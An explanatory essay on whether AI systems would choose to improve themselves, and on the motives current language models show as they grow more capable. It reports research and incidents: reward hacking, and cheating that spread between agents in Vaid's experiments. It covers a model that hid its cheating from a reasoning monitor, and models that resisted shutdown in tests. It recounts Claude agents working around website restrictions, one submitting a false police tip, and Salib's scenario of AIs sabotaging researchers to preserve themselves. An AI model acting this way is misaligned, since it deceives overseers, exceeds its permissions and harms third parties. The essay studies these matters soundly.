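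The superhuman squirrel may already be well past the level at which more intelligence stops being worthwhile. If it is at level 10 and each level takes one point a day to maintain, dropping to level 5 would save 5 points a day and lose only 0.7. On those figures, it should give up some of its intelligence, as the sea squirt does. It might still keep the extra intelligence to deal with a new threat, such as a new cat next door.

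### An alignment problem of its own

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) gives a different reason not to take the pills. Salib starts from the standard worry that people may build an AI more capable than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs, and argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI, or become one, would have the same worry.

Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a better one and copies its own objective into it. If that objective counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the two become rivals for metal. The first AI could avoid this by having both systems learn from one shared score. But a system may learn to value something that only correlated with a high score during training. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while the improved one discovers that casting them is faster and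 comes to value casting. The first AI would then consider the result a disaster, even though the world would have more paperclips.

Training has produced similar mistakes in real systems. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

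Salib thinks AI systems will probably learn to recognise this danger first, then how to improve themselves, and only then how to make an improved version keep their goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the alignment problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

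How much this should worry an agent depends on what it stands to gain. Let *q* be the chance that a step changes the agent's goals, and suppose that a changed agent would do nothing for the old ones. Ignoring other costs, a step from level *i* pays only if

(1 − q) × (result at level i + 1) > result at level i

For the squirrel, *q* has to be below about 1.2 percent at level 4 and below 0.4 percent at level 5. But an agent with an open-ended goal, whose results grow 2.7 times with each step, should accept any risk below 63 percent. If it took ten steps at a risk of 50 percent each, its goals would survive about once in a thousand tries. When they did, its results would be 22,000 times as large, so on average its results would still be about 21 times what they would be if it took no steps.

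Salib's argument is therefore strongest for contented agents, which have little reason to improve themselves anyway. It is weaker for his example, the paperclip-maker, unless keeping its goals is so difficult that each improvement would probably change them. Salib thinks this problem is about as hard for an AI as for us, but nobody can quantify *q*.

### Safer ways to improve

An agent can also become more capable without changing its goals. The squirrel could draw a map showing where its nuts are, and an AI could use better software tools or move to faster processors. Salib agrees that faster hardware is relatively safe, but he points out that getting it might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that a large change in speed could itself alter what a mind cares about.

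An AI could also make exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. But if its goal is to be the one that bends metal, each copy is a competitor. It could reduce that danger by giving each copy one short task and then deleting it. Keeping a backup of the original would help less, because an agent whose goals had changed might not want to restore it.

The online commenter truepath asked in *truepath's shortform* how an AI could keep improving itself if alignment is hard. Someone replied that a paperclip-making AI would have a strong reason to solve alignment for its own goal and then improve itself. Salib would agree, so the disagreement is about how long solving alignment would delay the improvement. A mind far beyond the human level might solve it very quickly, but the squirrel would still have little to gain from improving itself afterward.

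Rivals could make an agent accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a neighboring squirrel has taken a box of intelligence pills and will soon reduce our squirrel's chance of dinner to 60 percent. A pill that restored the chance to 99 percent would be worth taking even with a 10 percent risk of changing our squirrel's goals, because 0.9 × 99 percent is about 89 percent, which is still higher than 60.

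Salib expects AI systems to handle such races better than people do. They might show each other their code to prove what they intend, and there may be only a few of them at first. He suggests that the race might also resemble a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the others do. But people would keep building new systems, any of which could restart the race.

The existing AIs might then try to stop the people. Salib imagines them corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware. The AIs would have an extra motive, since developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. Salib presents this as a way AI might save humanity from superintelligence. It also means an AI could do a lot of damage just because it wanted to stay as it was.

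### Wanting to improve and being able to

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an agent's desire to become more intelligent is necessary but not sufficient for runaway growth. The agent must also be able to improve quickly. Benthall takes up an equation from Bostrom:

growth in intelligence = effort ÷ resistance

Resistance is how hard it is to make an agent more intelligent. Suppose two agents always want to improve, and each starts with an intelligence of 1 and applies effort equal to its current intelligence. The first agent's resistance stays at 10, so its intelligence grows continuously at 10 percent a month and reaches about 22,000 after a hundred months. The second agent's resistance is always ten times its intelligence, so its intelligence grows by 0.1 a month and reaches only 11 in the same time.

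Resistance could rise in this way if an agent found the easy improvements first. Benthall looks for limits on prediction, a skill that nearly every plan needs. An agent can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it can revise its starting assumptions intelligently only by learning from data. Eventually it needs better hardware or better data, and it can't get either just by thinking. The squirrel, for example, can't work out where the cat is this morning without looking outside its nest.

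This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could become all-powerful by rewriting its own code in isolation. It is weaker if the AI can run experiments and rent computers, or if its owners do both for it. Benthall acknowledges that it isn't decisive.

### Who does the wanting

Developers mostly decide how capable AI systems will be, just as researchers chose to breed the guppies in the experiments for bigger brains. If a company expects a level 6 system to earn more than it costs, it will build one, even if the system would have been content at level 5.

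Current AI systems may not have any real preference about becoming more intelligent. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from their book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that these systems probably don't yet. In the summer of 2025 they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it asked for a better memory of past conversations. They don't think such answers are very informative.

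An AI can help to build its successor without wanting one. A system that wants only to finish its task will fix a bug in a training program if asked, and the next model may be better as a result. Salib warns that people might use AI systems with no understanding of their own goals to build their successors. Such systems wouldn't hold back, because they wouldn't see anything to fear.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI already speeds up this work. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let it examine internal data and interview staff for about eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic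 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have moved at only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

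People were still in charge of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the acceleration came from researchers using the models as assistants. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but saw signs that this might soon change. The acceleration therefore doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, which was about what AI systems would choose if they had a say.

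The assessment is some evidence against Benthall's suggestion that improvement gets harder as systems become more intelligent. METR saw no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of those limits changed several times during the assessment.

METR's main measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,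 saying it could help other developers go faster.

While METR was doing this work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A developer that slowed down alone would be in the position of the squirrel with an ambitious neighbour.

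## What motives current AI systems show as they become more capable

The squirrel in the argument keeps the same drives as its intelligence grows. Engineers can't keep drives fixed in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most AI agents, because the training that makes it more capable also shapes what it tends to do.

Training usually begins with predicting the next word in vast amounts of human writing. The resulting model can continue a love letter or a ransom note, and has no preference between them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, don't count such a model as goal-directed, because it doesn't favour one outcome in the world over another. In their account, it typically gains goals when developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Developers also train it on tasks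 such as programming, where a computer can check the result. This training makes whatever the model did to score well more likely next time, whether or not the model understands why it scored well, much as evolution gave squirrels their urge to bury nuts.

This process can reward the wrong habits. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their ratings tend to agree with users. A model can also pass a programming test without solving the problem, by writing code that just returns the answer the test expects. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose.

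A model also keeps much from the writing it first learned to predict. In a 2026 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that the usual argument about power-seeking assumes a model that works out how best to achieve one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. In his view, they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among those characters. If he is right, a model has learned many characters, though it usually shows only one, and so differs from an agent with a few narrow drives. Amodei doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because some of the characters are villains.

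Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes little difference, because a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would behave much like one that wanted only paperclips. This fits the earlier point that a drive's breadth matters less than whether it is open-ended. But Amodei also thinks training can teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out every step from the goal. A programming model might understand that controlling the world's computers would help it finish a program, and still respond to a request for code by writing code. It is much less clear whether that habit would last as developers train models for longer and harder work, where planning is more useful.

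### The demand for longer tasks

METR, the evaluator that assessed Anthropic's research pace, also tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a chosen chance of success, such as 50 percent.

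In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

A time horizon in this sense measures the difficulty of a task by the hours a person would need, though a model may finish the same task much faster. It doesn't measure how far into the future a model's goals reach, so a model could complete a task that would take a person a month and have no goals beyond that task.

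Demand for agents that can do long tasks affects which tendencies developers reward. A customer with 27 hours of work doesn't want an agent that gives up at the first error message, so developers have good reason to train agents that keep going, try another approach and finish.

A drive to finish the current task looks satiable because it ends when the task does, but the user's choice of task determines how much is enough and how far ahead the agent has to plan. The same agent may accept both "Book me a train to Leeds", which has a clear end, and "Make this company as much money as you can", which doesn't.

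### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that further training on one narrow task can make a language model misbehave in many unrelated ways, which they called emergent misalignment. This resembles the widening of the chief's ambition, except that the change comes from more practice at one task rather than from learning about new tribes.

The same narrow training leads to much worse answers on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different training schedules, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also showed that a model's internal activity when it read a question, before any narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

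This suggests the narrow training partly brings out tendencies the model already had, which would fit Amodei's picture of an actor with many roles. It also means people can't tell what a model has learned just from what they taught it.

Reward hacking can lead to other bad behavior in a similar way. In a study published in late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a Claude model in environments Anthropic used for its real products. According to Amodei, the model was told not to cheat, but the environments made cheating possible. The model cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei attributes this to the model deciding that it must be a bad person.

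To remedy this, the researchers changed the instructions, asking the model to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments better. Amodei says this solved the problem because the model could go on seeing itself as good. Similarly, a child who takes a biscuit may start to feel like a thief if a parent has said no, but not if the parent has allowed it.

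The claim about how the model sees itself is hard to check. A simpler explanation is that characters in human writing who break one rule often break others, while characters who do as they are asked usually don't. Under either explanation, the misconduct could spread without the model reasoning that power would be useful. Instrumental convergence would not predict that a change of wording could stop the spread.

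Punishing reward hacking can have worse results than permitting it. Baker and colleagues used a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention in its reasoning. Breeders who inspect only outward behaviour also risk hiding a motive they meant to remove.

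### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

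In many of the experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each program. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
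| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat acts as permission, by showing what the group tolerates, or shows the agent a method that works. The results suggest it does both. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled "accepted", so permission matters. But about a third of them still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected, which permission can't explain.

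Vaid's agents cheated more when given a hint that cheating was acceptable, but in Anthropic's study, openly permitting cheating during training stopped it from leading to other kinds of misconduct. The results are compatible because how often a model cheats is a separate question from what else it learns from cheating. A developer might have to accept more cheating to get less of the other misconduct.

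The habit carried over to new problems. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. So most of the effect depended on what was in the conversation, and the model itself hadn't changed.

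To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every time, and nobody labelled any work as accepted. On the first problem, 11 percent of agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

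Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings in the team's chat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to 2. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is never labelled as accepted.

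Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models are always more honest. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the results may not apply to other work.

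These agents' motives were much less stable than those of a hungry squirrel, which wants nuts whether or not it has watched another squirrel steal some. With the same instructions not to cheat, the same model went from nearly always obeying to nearly always cheating because of a few lines in a file. Someone who had tested it alone would have thought it respected the rules fairly reliably.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

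In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models and found that at least the larger ones had consistent preferences. Models that only imitated whatever was in front of them ought to have inconsistent ones. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

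In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago. As models grew, a single scale of scores also predicted their choices better. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

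The models also seemed to value some things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result, for instance 70 percent versus 20 percent. Larger models tended to place more value on the starting points that were more likely to lead to good results. When the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the pattern disappeared.

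Some of the preferences were ones nobody would have chosen to give a model. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

To work out these rates of exchange, the researchers fitted each model's choices to the formula

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where *N* is the amount of something, *U* is how much the model values that amount, and *a* and *b* are constants. The formula often fitted very well. It implies that going from 10 units to 100 adds as much value as going from 1 to 10, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. A preference like this is open-ended, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. It falls somewhere between the squirrel's dinner and the paperclip-maker's paperclips.

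A preference that levelled off only at amounts much larger than those tested could produce the same fit. Many of the outcomes offered were also human lives or wellbeing, and we would not want a model to stop caring about saving more lives after the first thousand.

The tests also measured how models value delayed rewards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. If a reward loses half its value when delayed by a year, it keeps 17 percent after five years on the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the delay in years. It would keep only 3 percent if its value halved every year. An agent with the hyperbolic curve therefore has more reason to make long plans. But people also discount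 this way, so the models may have learned the pattern from us.

Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI power without force, and this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, with a few exceptions. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself makes a system want control. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would predict, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. In some laboratory tests, models from several developers have tried to avoid being shut down, though critics consider the situations artificial.

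All of these preferences were measured by asking models questions, so a model that says it dislikes seizing power may have learned that this is the right thing to say. Coherent preferences may also be modest, since the squirrel's are extremely coherent and it still stays in the garden.

### Failing in a different way each time

A model with a steady but mistaken goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They split the models' errors into two parts:

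error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other.

Suppose two models are asked how many nuts are in a bowl that holds 10. One always answers 13, while the other answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both are off by 3 every time, so both have an average squared error of 9. All of the first model's error is bias. The second model's answers average 10, which is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

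Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent they were, meaning that more of their error came from variance. When the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were clearly more incoherent, although they were right about as often. The difficulty of the questions therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

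The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that works step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Making these models larger reduced bias (consistent error) faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

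Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the chess robot is a poor example of how these systems will fail. An AI running a power station might cause an explosion because it lost track of what it was doing, even if its only goal was to generate electricity.

However, it is difficult to infer motives from errors, because high variance can come from having no stable goal or from having one and being bad at reaching it. A squirrel might try to get into a bird feeder by the pole, then a branch, then the washing line, and fall somewhere different each time. Its results vary a lot, but it clearly wants the food on every attempt.

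The models are also old, and newer ones complete much longer tasks. An agent that couldn't correct its mistakes would need to get each step right 99.3 percent of the time to have an even chance of finishing a 100-step task, and 99.93 percent for 1,000 steps. The growth in time horizons therefore suggests that models have become steadier, better at correcting themselves, or both. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, although this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo actions such as sending an email.

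They also make an exception for badly specified rewards, because their tasks had clear right answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may get better at pursuing it, and bias will then make up most of its error. Reward hacking is an example, as when a model writes a program that reliably passes a faulty test without doing the intended task.

These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Choosing between two outcomes takes one word, while repairing software can take hundreds of actions. A model could have fairly stable preferences and still stray from them during a long task.

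### Tasks pushed too far

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

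One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It came across a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip because the page had a form to fill in. According to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. In other cases, models got around restrictions to reach data that a site charged for.

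An agent can behave this way even when its goal is small and has a clear end, such as filling in one form or fetching one set of data. The trouble comes from how little the agent weighs against that goal, the quantity called C in the earlier inequality. A squirrel that works around an obstacle risks cold and cats, but a model risks nothing of its own, so its C comes only from training and instructions, which apparently didn't make it high enough in the police case.

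These incidents give some support to instrumental convergence, since getting past obstacles helps with almost any task. But the models went around a particular obstacle, and the published accounts don't describe them gathering power for later use. The incidents fit better with the idea that an agent with narrow drives can do harm without being ambitious.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. It had already strengthened its defences that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model is aggressively trying to get out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests and found no case of a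 model breaking out of its secure test environment to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. However, models had exploited mistakes people made when setting up some of the environments.

Training AI agents to be less persistent can make them less useful, since persistence is much of what customers pay for. An agent is doing its job when it finds another way to finish a task after discovering that a file is missing, but if it does the same after a website refuses access, it may be gaining unauthorized access. It has to distinguish deliberate restrictions from faults, which even conscientious people sometimes fail to do.

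### Capable systems without goals

Bengio and colleagues would prefer that the most capable AI systems have no goals. They describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. They think an AI needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Engineers might be able to remove an AI's goals and keep the rest, which an animal breeder can't do with a squirrel's drives.

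Their proposed system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. The first forms theories that could explain what people have observed, and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits the evidence. The second uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to lower blood pressure and get the answer 70 percent, but the system would have no stake in whether anyone took the drug. In that respect it would resemble the professor who, for seven years, answered his neurologist's questions well without asking any himself.

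An AI system can influence events just by answering a question. For example, a confident forecast that a candidate will lose may keep the candidate's supporters at home. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system estimate what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. They also restrict its output to probabilities and give it no lasting memory, where a goal could persist.

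They hope a system without goals could speed up research and also check the work of ordinary agents, which do have goals, by estimating the harm an action might do and blocking it if the risk is too high.

The main reason for doubt is that someone could easily supply the missing goals. A user could ask the system what a clever agent would do next to make a million dollars, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. The combination would then pursue the goal, even though the system still had no goals of its own. The user would be like the squirrel's owner, but wouldn't need walnuts to motivate the system.

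Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They propose having another copy of the system judge each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the chance of harm is above some threshold. This guardrail would have to look at the whole plan. If it allowed any step with less than a 1 percent chance of harm, a plan of 100 steps, each with an independent risk of 0.9 percent, would pass every check and still have about a 60 percent chance of doing harm. The guardrail also works only while the person running the system leaves it switched on. For this reason among others, Bengio and colleagues say technical measures need the support of laws and international treaties.

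Companies would have a strong reason to build the loop that turns a model's probabilities into actions. A customer who wants 27 hours of software work done has little use for the probabilities alone, and will probably pay more for a system that does the work.
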